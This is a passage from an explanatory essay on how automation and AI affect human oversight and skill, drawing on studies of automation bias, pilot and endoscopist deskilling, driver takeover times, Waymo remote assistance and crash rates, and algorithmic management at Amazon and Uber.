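Bainbridge's running picture is close to what later researchers called situation awareness. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested its link with automation in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). People did a car navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists. The level of automation ranged from none to full. The system then failed, and everyone had to decide alone.

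People with lower situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. Those who had used more automation could still report basic facts, but they understood less of what the facts meant. The amount of awareness they lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from working out decisions to passively receiving them. If so, a better display will not fully solve the problem, because a person can see all the information without having thought about it.

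The evidence from real workplaces is weaker. Situation awareness tended to fall as automation increased in the mostly student experiments that Onnasch and colleagues reviewed, but it rose among Jamieson and Skraaning's nuclear operators. Trained operators may use the time that automation saves to keep track of the whole plant, whereas students in a one-hour experiment have no reason to use the time that way.

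Bainbridge cited evidence that automation can either reduce or increase operators' planning. In one simulator study, pilots using autopilot reported planning less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, presumably because the autopilot was dealing with them. They planned more when the aircraft itself had an emergency, because the autopilot freed them to think.

### Automation bias

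Monitors can also make mistakes by relying on the machine's output instead of checking other evidence, a tendency called automation bias. They make an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, and a commission error when they follow a wrong instruction from the machine even though other evidence contradicts it.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Linda Skitka describes an experiment she ran with Kathleen Mosier and others on both kinds of error. Eighty students did a simulated flying task in which they tracked a target with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever they passed a marker on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. Of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce 6 and gave wrong instructions for 6. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their other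 instruments were always accurate.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six. The students thought the aid was right about 82% of the time, below the true figure of 94%, so overconfidence in the aid does not explain these errors.

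The aid still improved their total score. The middle row of the table combines the two kinds of failure, and its figures follow from Skitka's averages.

| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 that it missed or got wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

With the aid, students gave about 0.13 more correct responses per event it handled well and about 0.52 fewer per event it did not. At those rates, the aid would have to fail on about one event in five before students did better without it. This assumes that they would treat a worse aid in the same way and that all events matter equally. The second assumption is the weaker one for a cockpit or a hospital, where a rare event that the machine misses may be fatal.

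The comparison of omission errors is good causal evidence, since both groups faced the same events and only one had the aid. But the participants were students with a few minutes' training, and nothing serious depended on their answers. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found the same bias in experts and in teams, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it.

### Pilots who seldom fly by hand

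These experiments measured attention and judgement over minutes or hours, which is too short a time for anyone to lose a skill. A person's attention can return as soon as they resume the task, but deskilling happens more slowly and is harder to reverse. It can mean that someone loses a skill they once had or never acquires it.

Airline pilots are a good test of whether skills decay without use, because they all learn to fly by hand and then mostly use the autopilot. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann asked 126 airline pilots to fly an approach to landing by hand in a simulator, using only basic instruments. Long-haul pilots strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience did, as one would expect from Bainbridge's account.

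The study compares existing groups, so it cannot isolate the effect of automation. Long-haul pilots also make far fewer landings per month than short-haul pilots, and would do so even without autopilots. The results are therefore stronger evidence that manual skill needs recent practice than that autopilots reduced that practice.

For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested the handling and thinking skills of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, varying the amount of automation. The pilots' handling of the controls and scanning of the instruments were mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising an instrument failure. Pilots who had let their minds wander while the automation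 flew tended to do worse on these mental tasks.

In this small group, the fine timing of manual control held up better than the ability to work out what was happening, although Bainbridge had thought that timing was especially likely to fade. An airline that checks only whether its pilots can hold a course by hand could miss the larger loss of skill.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Recent evidence on deskilling from AI comes largely from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera to find and remove adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. An AI system can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

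Four Polish centres introduced such a system in late 2021 and used it only on some days. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average.

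Their detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination did not change.

The doctors may have lost skill, though three months is a short time to lose skill built up over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it, and cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved over less of the image when they had AI help. If they are right, the doctors had formed a habit of waiting for the machine's marker, which is closer to complacency than to lost skill.

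Other changes at the clinics might also explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The study has no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel, so it can't show whether they worked faster as the clinics became busier. Detection rates fell furthest at two centres that began with high rates, and part of that fall could be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

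The examinations with AI also give reason to doubt that deskilling is the whole explanation. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before they had AI. After adjustment, this difference could be due to chance. But trials suggest that AI helps doctors find adenomas, so a lower rate with AI may mean that the patients or the clinics had changed.

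*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after its removal. It analyses 5,013 examinations carried out between November 2021 and June 2025. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp, or growth, of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Three of the six did better after its removal than before they had AI, and three did worse.

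This larger trial does not refute the Polish result. Its confidence interval is still consistent with a fall of as much as 24% in experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp, which would take the rate from 28% to about 23%. These doctors also did not find more polyps with AI on, so they may have relied on it so little that removing it had little effect.

The two studies also measured different situations. The Polish doctors switched between days with AI and days without, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear some time after doctors stop using AI. A habit of waiting for the marker would fade in this way. Neither study ran the clearest test, which would be to assign some doctors to use AI and others to go without it for months.

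*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. That is very little support for a general claim that AI deskills doctors. Until someone repeats the result, it is best treated as a warning about how experienced doctors may behave when the system is off.

### Skills that beginners do not acquire

Someone who learns a job with the machine already in place may have no skill from before automation to fall back on. Bainbridge predicted this problem for later generations of operators, and researchers can now test it directly by teaching some people with AI and others without.

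*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, reports such a trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. After a teacher explained a mathematics topic, the students practised it. One group had only their notes and textbooks, a second had an ordinary chat interface to the language model GPT-4, and a third had a version with teachers' instructions to give hints instead of answers. All the students then sat an exam without AI.

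During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised scores by 48% and the tutoring version by 127%. In the exam, students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while students who had used the tutoring version did about as well as those without AI. Many in the ordinary chatbot group had simply asked for the answers, and they did not think they had learned less.

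Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found something similar among adults in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 programmers, mostly early in their careers, to complete tasks with an unfamiliar programming library. Half had an AI assistant. In a quiz soon afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the group without it averaged 67%, with the widest gap on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished the tasks slightly sooner, but the difference could have been due to chance.

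Some programmers in the AI group asked the assistant conceptual questions or requested explanations, and they tended to score better than those who let it write the code. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so those who scored better may just have been more eager to learn. The Turkish trial is better evidence that the tool's design matters, because the researchers assigned the students to the two versions.

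Both trials used random assignment, so they are much stronger causal evidence than the studies of pilots and doctors. But they measured learning over a short period, too short to find out whether participants became less able professionals. A programmer who understands a library poorly after an hour might catch up over months of using it, or might never need to.

Seven of the less experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial, who had each done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies when they started, found polyps in 31.9% of examinations before AI and 39.5% with it. After AI was removed, the rate was 36.3%, which was not clearly different from the starting rate once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between the doctors. The researchers had expected the improvement to last, but the doctors seem to have learned little from AI that they could use without it.

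They don't seem to have lost anything either, but this is harder to judge. Their examinations in the last phase took place an average of 17 months after those in the first, and beginners normally improve with experience, so AI might have held back some of that improvement without causing a visible decline. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, which makes the estimate less certain.

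Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's concern to AI agents, systems that carry out many steps with little human direction. They argue that people who learn a task by delegating it may never gain the knowledge they need to supervise the agent. Experts face the same difficulty just outside their speciality, for example when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar language. This position paper draws on other people's studies, most of which do not follow supervisors over time. The programming trial supports one part of the argument, because the AI group did worst at finding errors, the skill a supervisor of such an agent most needs.

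Employers may not notice the loss of skill for years. While experienced staff remain, they can correct what beginners miss, as the former manual operators did in the plants Bainbridge described.

### When a lost skill still matters

People have given up many skills without much harm. Most engineers, for example, no longer need to know how to use a slide rule. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study that has the same title as the study, object to treating every such change as damage and prefer the term "skill reallocation". A doctor who no longer has to search every frame for polyps might spend more effort on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when AI is absent or misleading.

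The Polish study does not show that the doctors reallocated their effort, although that is plausible. If they had put it to better use, some other result should have improved, and none clearly did. The number of cancers found rose from six to eight, which could easily be chance.

Whether patients gain overall depends on how often AI is available and how much it helps. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 points. If that gain is relative to doctors' detection rate before AI arrived, and their rate really does fall 6 points below that level when AI is off, AI would have to be on in more than about 43% of examinations (6 / 14.1) for the average detection rate to rise.

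But doctors in those trials often examined some patients with AI and others without it. Budzyń and colleagues point out that reliance on AI may already have made the doctors worse at the examinations without it, which would make AI look better than it is. If the whole 6-point loss was already present, the true gain over the old rate is 2.1 points, and doctors would have to use AI in about 74% of examinations (6 / 8.1) to match the old rate overall. If AI brings no gain, as in several studies of routine practice, any loss of unaided skill would leave patients worse off.

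The value of manual skill also depends on whether work can stop when the machine fails. Bainbridge accepted that a process could shut down automatically if stopping it was easy and cheap. She also thought that failures which develop within seconds need an automatic response, because even a skilled operator could not react in time. Manual skill is most valuable when people have time to act but cannot safely stop. It therefore matters more in an aircraft, which has to keep flying, than in a clinic, which can usually postpone an examination until its AI system is working again.

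## How drivers become the backup for the car

Unlike an aircraft, a car on a motorway can stop if its automation fails, but stopping in a fast lane is dangerous, and the driver may have only seconds to act. Carmakers still sell systems that do much of the driving and depend on a person to step in when something goes wrong.

### Who watches the road and who acts

Engineers usually classify these systems by the six levels in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an industry standard. The levels differ mainly in who has to watch the road and who has to act when the system fails or meets something it can't handle.

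| Level | What the system does | Who watches the road | Who acts when the system fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No continuous steering or speed control | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Steering or speed | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Steering and speed | Driver | Driver, at once |
| 3 | All the driving, in some conditions | System | Driver, when the system asks |
| 4 | All the driving, in some conditions | System | System |
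| 5 | All the driving, wherever a person could drive | System | System |

At level 2 the car controls steering and speed, but the driver must be ready to take over "with or without warning", according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an American carmakers' association. The online guide *Driving Automation Definitions* gives motorists this rule: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving." At level 3 the system also monitors the road, so the driver may read or watch a film but must respond to a request to take over.

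At Levels 2 and 3, the car does the driving and the driver stays on call. Level 2 drivers have to monitor the car, and people in this kind of job tend to check less often when the machine behaves consistently. Level 3 drivers don't have to monitor, but they return to the controls without having followed the traffic.

### A takeover in steps

A takeover starts when the car gives an alert or the driver notices a danger. The driver then has to look up, work out what is happening, decide whether to brake or steer, and move hands and feet to the controls. Researchers call the time available for this the time budget. It runs out when the car hits something or reaches a place where the system can't drive.

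Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The mean of the 520 average takeover times, measured under different conditions, was 2.72 seconds. A car that kept travelling at 110 km/h would cover 83 metres in that time. The table converts this and other results in the same way.

| | Time | Distance at 110 km/h |
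|---|---|---|
| Shortest average in any condition | 0.69 s | 21 m |
| Mean of all averages | 2.72 s | 83 m |
| Longest average in any condition | 19.79 s | 606 m |
| Extra time when holding a phone or other device | 1.33 s | 41 m |
| Extra time after having eyes closed | 1.19 s | 36 m |
| Extra time when the alert is only visual, compared with a sound | 1.41 s | 43 m |
| Extra time for a first takeover, compared with a second | 1.00 s | 31 m |

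The longest average response time comes from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry. Drivers generally took longer when they were given more time. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish how fast drivers can respond from how fast they choose to.

Real motorists may well be slower than these averages in an emergency. Most of the experiments tested the same people several times, and people respond about a second faster once they have been through one takeover. A motorist may go months without one. Almost all the experiments also used simulators, where a slow response can't hurt anyone. The averages also leave out participants who never responded, although drivers who don't respond are the most likely to crash.

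### Hands on the wheel and awareness of the road

Takeover experiments measure the time until the driver first uses the controls. Many count a takeover as complete when the driver has turned the wheel by 2 degrees or pressed the brake by 10%. A driver can do either without knowing whether the next lane is empty.

Drivers can take over quickly but badly. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers with little time responded quickly but braked or swerved violently. Drivers with more time often checked their mirrors or adjusted their seating position first. Other traffic added about half a second to takeover times, probably because drivers looked around before acting.

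Zhang and colleagues summarise two earlier reviews of how much time a driver needs to take over well. One judged that less than 7 seconds was too short for a fully distracted driver, and the other found 10 seconds adequate. At 110 km/h, a car travels 214 metres in 7 seconds and 306 metres in 10, compared with 83 metres in the average time before drivers first use the controls. Drivers need the extra seconds to understand the scene and complete the manoeuvre.

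A car that keeps its speed must detect a stationary obstacle from more than 300 metres away to give the driver 10 seconds' warning. Zhang and colleagues think engineers would gain more from longer-range sensors, or from cars that warn one another, than from new kinds of alert. They also caution that their data can't establish a safe time budget, because averages give little information about the slowest drivers.

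### Checking that the driver is watching

Many cars with level 2 systems are designed to detect whether the driver is paying attention. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, began rating these safeguards in 2024. To earn a good rating, a car has to monitor the driver's gaze and hands and give several kinds of alert that grow more urgent. It must also involve the driver in automatic lane changes and switch off its automated features if the driver unfastens the seat belt, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Most partially automated vehicles lack proper safeguards, IIHS reports* (2024).

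IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) reports that none of the first 14 systems earned a good rating. One was rated acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. The poor systems included Ford's BlueCruise and Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving.

The ratings assess what a system is designed to do, so they don't measure how many crashes a better design would prevent. Even the best camera can only detect where a driver is looking. Endsley and Kiris's experiment suggests that a driver could look at the road and pass the monitor's check without understanding what is happening there.

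### The crash record of partial automation

Automatic emergency braking, which many cars have at every level of automation, leaves the person driving and acts as a backup, intervening only if they seem about to crash. Level 2 reverses these roles by making the driver the backup, so comparing the two gives some evidence about which arrangement works better.

In *Convenience or safety system?*, Cicchino (2024) examined whether partial automation reduced rear-end and lane-departure crashes beyond what emergency braking and lane-departure prevention already achieved, using crash rates for Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017. IIHS (2024) reported that partial automation brought no additional safety benefit in these vehicles, and its president, David Harkey, called the technology "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats".

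Insurance claims for the Nissans show a similar pattern. CleanTechnica (2024) reports that claims for damage to other vehicles were 8% lower for cars with collision warning and emergency braking, but that adding partial automation brought no further reduction. This is a little surprising, because drivers who use adaptive cruise control, one of the two main components of partial automation, tend to keep longer following distances and change lanes less. Inattention might cancel out that advantage, though these studies do not measure inattention.

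The finding also doesn't show that partial automation causes crashes. The insurance comparison is between cars with and without the equipment, so any effect, good or bad, would be hard to see if owners seldom switched it on. The cars are old, and newer systems may do better or worse.

### Remote staff for cars with no driver

A level 4 car has to get itself to safety without a person's help. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs level 4 taxis in several American cities. Its cars can still contact remote assistants for help, who see the surroundings through the car's sensors and might suggest a way round an obstacle.

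In early 2026, seven companies answered questions about these assistants from Edward Markey, a US senator: Aurora (2026), which makes driverless lorries, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven said the assistants mainly give information or advice, and the vehicle's own system decides whether to use it. Motional's assistants, for example, can approve a plan that the car proposes or suggest another path, but cannot steer or brake.

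Two companies said their staff can move a car more directly. Tesla's staff may drive one remotely as a last resort, but they can take control only when it is almost stationary, and the car limits them to 10 mph (16 km/h). Specially trained staff at Waymo can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph to leave a traffic lane, but the company said nobody had used this tool outside training.

The assistants have less authority than a backup driver, but usually more time. A taxi that needs help can often stop and wait for an answer, so nobody has to understand the scene and swerve within three seconds. Waymo's assistants answer a request, usually within seconds, and then return to a shared pool rather than watching particular cars continuously. This spares them long periods of monitoring, but it also means they have not seen what led up to each problem.

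According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty at any one time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about one assistant for every 43 cars, though there would be fewer cars on the road per assistant whenever some of the fleet was parked. Waymo keeps the actual ratio confidential.

Nobody outside the companies knows how much the cars depend on this help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that all seven companies refused to say how often staff intervene. Motional disclosed that unusual fixed obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. Because the total number of interactions is unknown, these percentages show which problems the software has learned to handle but not how often it still needs a person.

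Older evidence is contradictory. In the letter that began the inquiry, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cited an anonymous former Waymo operator who reported intervening about 30 times a day. Waymo had officially reported that its automated system gave up control 21 times (called "disengagements") over more than 600,000 miles in 2020. The two figures may count different things.

The companies also say that their cars would reject dangerous advice, but at least one did not. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. One case can't show how often this happens, but it shows that advice can have much the same effect as control.

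Communication delay is another risk. The companies that disclosed their average delays reported one-way figures of about 80 to 300 milliseconds, and Markey's staff cite research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In 300 milliseconds, a car moves about 1.3 metres at Tesla's limit of 10 mph (16 km/h) and about 9 metres at 110 km/h. Tesla did not disclose its delay. According to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, Tesla filed a report in July 2026 of a crash listed in US regulators' data as a remote-operator collision.

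### How often driverless taxis crash

The largest independent comparison, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same four cities from 2021 to 2024. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 and 4.06 crashes per million miles. The rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

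Companies have to report even minor crashes of driverless cars to the regulator, while many minor crashes by human drivers go unrecorded. Researchers therefore read 736 reports and judged which crashes a person would normally have reported to the police. Carrier Management (2026) reports that 64 of the crashes they selected involved Waymo cars in driverless operation, over about 50 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 203 such crashes over that distance at their usual rate. The two rates would be equal only if the researchers had mistakenly left out nearly 140 Waymo crashes.

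Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Austin was the one city where Waymo's crash rate was higher than the human rate. Waymo's own figures for Austin, which run to June 2026 and count only crashes with injuries, show 84% fewer such crashes than the human benchmark.

By then, Waymo had covered 271.3 million driverless miles across all its cities, with 82% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark for human drivers. It had about 3 crashes that caused serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58, a reduction of 95%. There were also 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

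Waymo calculates these figures itself, and its choices affect them. For example, it raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without that adjustment, its cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The independent study also found a large difference.

The results apply to a narrow kind of driving. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars keep to urban roads mapped in advance, and Waymo's human benchmark excludes motorways, where many drivers would most like to hand over control. The IIHS study had mileage data only for Waymo, so its crash rates don't cover other companies' cars.

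These figures support the argument that removing the driver can be safer than keeping one as backup. But they compare driverless taxis with ordinary human driving, which includes drunk and exhausted drivers, rather than with the same taxis monitored by an attentive supervisor. A supervisor could in principle catch some of the taxi's remaining errors, though the takeover experiments suggest this would be hard with only a few seconds' warning, and the record of partial automation shows little evidence that backup drivers add safety.

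The argument only works for a car that can handle its own failures. Without a driver, a level 2 car would have nobody to handle the situations its designers left to the driver. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* describes a US government proposal to drop the brake-pedal requirement for cars with higher levels of automation, which would allow designs that passengers could not take over.

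### Taxi and lorry drivers

Automated driving may give private motorists free time, but it may leave taxi and lorry drivers without a living. Remote assistance can replace only a small part of the lost work. A conventional taxi needs a driver whenever it is on the road, while Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty for its 3,000 cars. About half of its assistants work in the Philippines, so a taxi driver in Phoenix could not easily move into one of those jobs.

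Companies can choose where to base their remote assistants, however. Aurora employs all its assistants in the United States, and *Bot Auto to use U.S.-based remote assistants for its autonomous trucking operations* (Guthrie, 2026) reports that another driverless lorry company plans to do the same. Markey's office found that Florida was the only state to require this.

Some drivers do move into the new work. Aurora has retrained some of its former vehicle operators, who hold commercial licences, as remote assistants. They work 12-hour day or night shifts and receive bonuses and company shares as well as pay. But Aurora does not say how many it retrained, and they already worked for the company; they were not lorry drivers who had lost work to its vehicles.

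Driverless fleets also need mechanics, electricians and people to clean the cars. Waymo told Markey that it brings hundreds of such jobs to the cities it serves. Reist (2026), in *Cleaning Up Poop*, interviews a worker at a Waymo depot who has had to clean human faeces from the back seat. Taxi drivers may have to clean up after passengers too, but they also drive and collect fares.

In their letters, the companies describe new jobs but don't estimate how many existing ones their services displace, so the letters can't show whether drivers as a group gain or lose. Counting dismissals would not settle it either, because many taxi drivers are self-employed and lose income without being dismissed when passengers choose driverless cars. Some driverless trips may also be extra journeys that would not have gone to a human driver.

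Lorry drivers have begun to contest driverless lorries before the change reaches most of them. CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules* reports that the Californian branch of the Teamsters, a union that represents many lorry drivers, announced a lawsuit over new state rules in August 2026. The rules let companies apply to test and run heavy lorries with no driver. If the union wins, its members could gain time to bargain over retraining or pay while companies still need them to drive.

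## How software takes over managers' decisions

In many warehouses, hotels and taxi firms, software has taken over part of the manager's work, while people still pick the goods, clean the rooms and drive the cars. Researchers call this algorithmic management, meaning the use of software to assign, monitor, rate, pay or discipline workers. Workers deal with a program where they used to deal with a person, and supervisors no longer make some of the decisions they used to make.

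### Six parts of a manager's job

A manager assigns work, gives instructions, monitors progress, rates the results, and rewards or disciplines staff. *Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) reviews research on how employers use software to control workers and sorts the methods into six types. These match the parts of a manager's job fairly well, although one type, "restricting", covers more than assigning work.

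| Manager's task | Kellogg and colleagues' term | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning | Restricting | Limits the jobs, shifts or information that a worker can see |
| Instructing | Recommending | Prompts the worker to make the choice the employer prefers |
| Monitoring | Recording | Collects detailed data on the work, often in real time |
| Rating | Rating | Combines scores from customers, colleagues and managers, or predicts future performance |
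| Rewarding | Rewarding | Gives quick rewards for approved behaviour, sometimes in the form of a game |
| Disciplining | Replacing | Removes workers who fall below a standard and finds others |

Employers could control work without a supervisor's constant presence long before they used software, because assembly lines set the pace and rulebooks set the method. But a supervisor usually still judged how well someone had worked, often months afterwards. Software can collect many more kinds of data and respond immediately. It can also use input from people outside the firm, such as customers. Workers often can't find out how it reaches its results.

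Uber did not let drivers see a passenger's destination before they accepted a ride, so they could not easily judge whether the ride would be profitable. In one large warehouse, handheld scanners recorded whether workers were late or searched the wrong bin. A program turned the data into a score and alerted a manager when someone's score was consistently low. Small savings can justify such systems in a large firm. The delivery company UPS estimated that saving each driver one minute a day could be worth almost $15 million.

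Many of the best-known examples come from online platforms, but the review *Algorithmic Management* cites clear evidence of the same methods in other workplaces. *SB 947* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes hotel software that sends housekeepers instructions as guests check in, then reorders their tasks and reassigns them among staff when conditions change.

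### What workers and supervisors lose

Workers lose discretion over how they do their jobs. Kellogg and colleagues describe a telecommunications company whose software recommended which customers its salespeople should approach. The salespeople, whose pay depended on commission, could not see the reasons for the recommendations, which often contradicted their judgement. They only appeared to comply, and the company eventually dismissed many of them.

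Workers also lose the chance to persuade a supervisor. A supervisor can excuse a worker who was late because of a sick child, but a program can take the reason into account only if its designers provided a way to enter it. Kellogg and colleagues found that on some platforms the software often prevented workers from ever speaking to a human manager.

When software takes over a decision, the supervisor may still have to deliver it. A supervisor who has to tell a worker about a warning issued by software may not know how the program weighed the evidence and may have no power to withdraw the warning. The worker will still argue with the supervisor, who needs the team's cooperation the next day. In a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder, a CV-writing website, 60% of managers used AI for critical decisions about workers, such as raises and dismissals. A fifth of those, or about 12% of all the managers,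 let AI make final decisions without any human input. The survey relies on managers' own accounts, and unions and other supporters of regulation cited it in the California committee's analysis.

A firm whose software assigns and monitors work could give each supervisor a larger team or remove a layer of management. Kellogg and colleagues cite research on companies where software now checks stock, combines products into an order and informs the customer, tasks people used to coordinate. This is evidence that software can do some of a manager's work at lower cost, but not that firms employ fewer managers as a result. Firms could instead have the same supervisors spend more time on training or on cases the software handles badly.

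### When software may treat workers better

Workers can benefit when software takes over a manager's decisions. A worker whose supervisor gives the best shifts to friends has good reason to prefer a program that applies one rule to everyone. Business groups in California argued that automated tools can help combat bias in decisions about staff. Software can also improve the work. Crisis Text Line, an American charity, used it to decide which messages its volunteer counsellors should answer first, and the wait for people at high risk fell from 120 seconds to 39.

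But software can be unfair too. Customers who rate workers may be prejudiced, and nobody holds them to account the way an employer might hold a manager to account. The committee's analysis describes a company that put AI cameras in its delivery vans to assess its drivers. The system penalised drivers when other cars cut them off, and some lost their bonuses. A fault in a program can harm more people than a biased supervisor can, because it can affect every driver in the company rather than one team. But the fault may also be easier to find and correct, because the company can test the program on thousands of recorded cases.

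A fair assessment would compare the software with the supervisor it replaced, but researchers often lack the data to do this. Kellogg and colleagues concede that without knowing what would have happened under the old process, nobody can be sure whether the software or the old process is more biased.

### Amazon's automatic warnings

In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon wrote to the US National Labor Relations Board about a worker the company had dismissed from its Baltimore warehouse. The lawyer said that Amazon's system tracked each worker's productivity and generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) reports that after the news site The Verge published the letter in 2019, an Amazon spokesperson called it "absolutely not true" that an automatic system dismissed employees, and the company said that supervisors could override the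 process.

Both statements could be true. If the system issued a dismissal and a supervisor could then stop it, the supervisor was on the loop, at about level 6 of the ten-step scale, and the dismissal would have gone ahead unless the supervisor intervened.

Amazon said it dismissed about 300 full-time workers at its Baltimore warehouse for inefficiency between August 2017 and September 2018. That equals about 12% of the warehouse's full-time staff of about 2,500, but the share of everyone who worked there during those months would be lower if the company replaced workers who left.

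The 300 dismissals are the ones that went through. Judging how much authority supervisors kept would require knowing how many more they had stopped. The override was a substantial power if they had blocked another 300, but it mattered very little if they had blocked only two or three, unless the system was nearly always right. It would also help to know whether supervisors who stopped a dismissal had to justify it to someone more senior.

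One of the measures was "time off task", the minutes when a worker's scanner sat idle. A scanner sits idle when a worker is resting, but also when the worker is helping a colleague or waiting for a blocked aisle to clear. A supervisor on the floor could see the difference. In 2021 Amazon began averaging the measure over a longer period, which makes one bad day less damaging but does not give the supervisor more say.

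### The Uber drivers in Amsterdam

Judges in the Netherlands have examined in detail how much a human reviewer contributed to dismissals. Four drivers went to court after Uber closed their accounts for alleged fraud. They relied on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. Losing their accounts clearly had serious effects on the drivers, who could no longer earn money through Uber, so the main dispute was whether a person had really taken part in the decisions.

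Uber said that its software first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and that two members of a risk team then considered each case. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber's protocols required them to look at other facts besides the software's findings. The lower court accepted this as human involvement. WageIndicator's *March 2021* reports that the court relied on the requirement that two employees agree before Uber closed an account.

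In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in three of the four cases. Uber had not explained how its staff influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court had no examples or figures for drivers whom the risk team in Kraków had spoken to before making a final decision. The court concluded that Uber had not shown the review to be much more than "a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Turner (2023), a barrister who assisted the drivers.

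The remaining driver lost on this point because Uber had held an interview before closing the account, which was enough to make real human intervention plausible. This driver at least had a chance to persuade someone, but an interview can be a formality, and the court did not have to decide whether this one was fair.

The ruling is stronger evidence of what Uber could prove than of what its staff did. Staff may have thought hard about some of these cases without recording it. But a company that wants to rely on human review is well placed to document it, and two signatures on each decision were not enough to prove it.

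In this case and two others decided on the same day, the court treated more than dismissals as automated decisions. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) lists the other processes at Uber and Ola, a rival firm: assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and scoring them for the likelihood of fraud. Together with closing accounts, these cover most of what a manager does.

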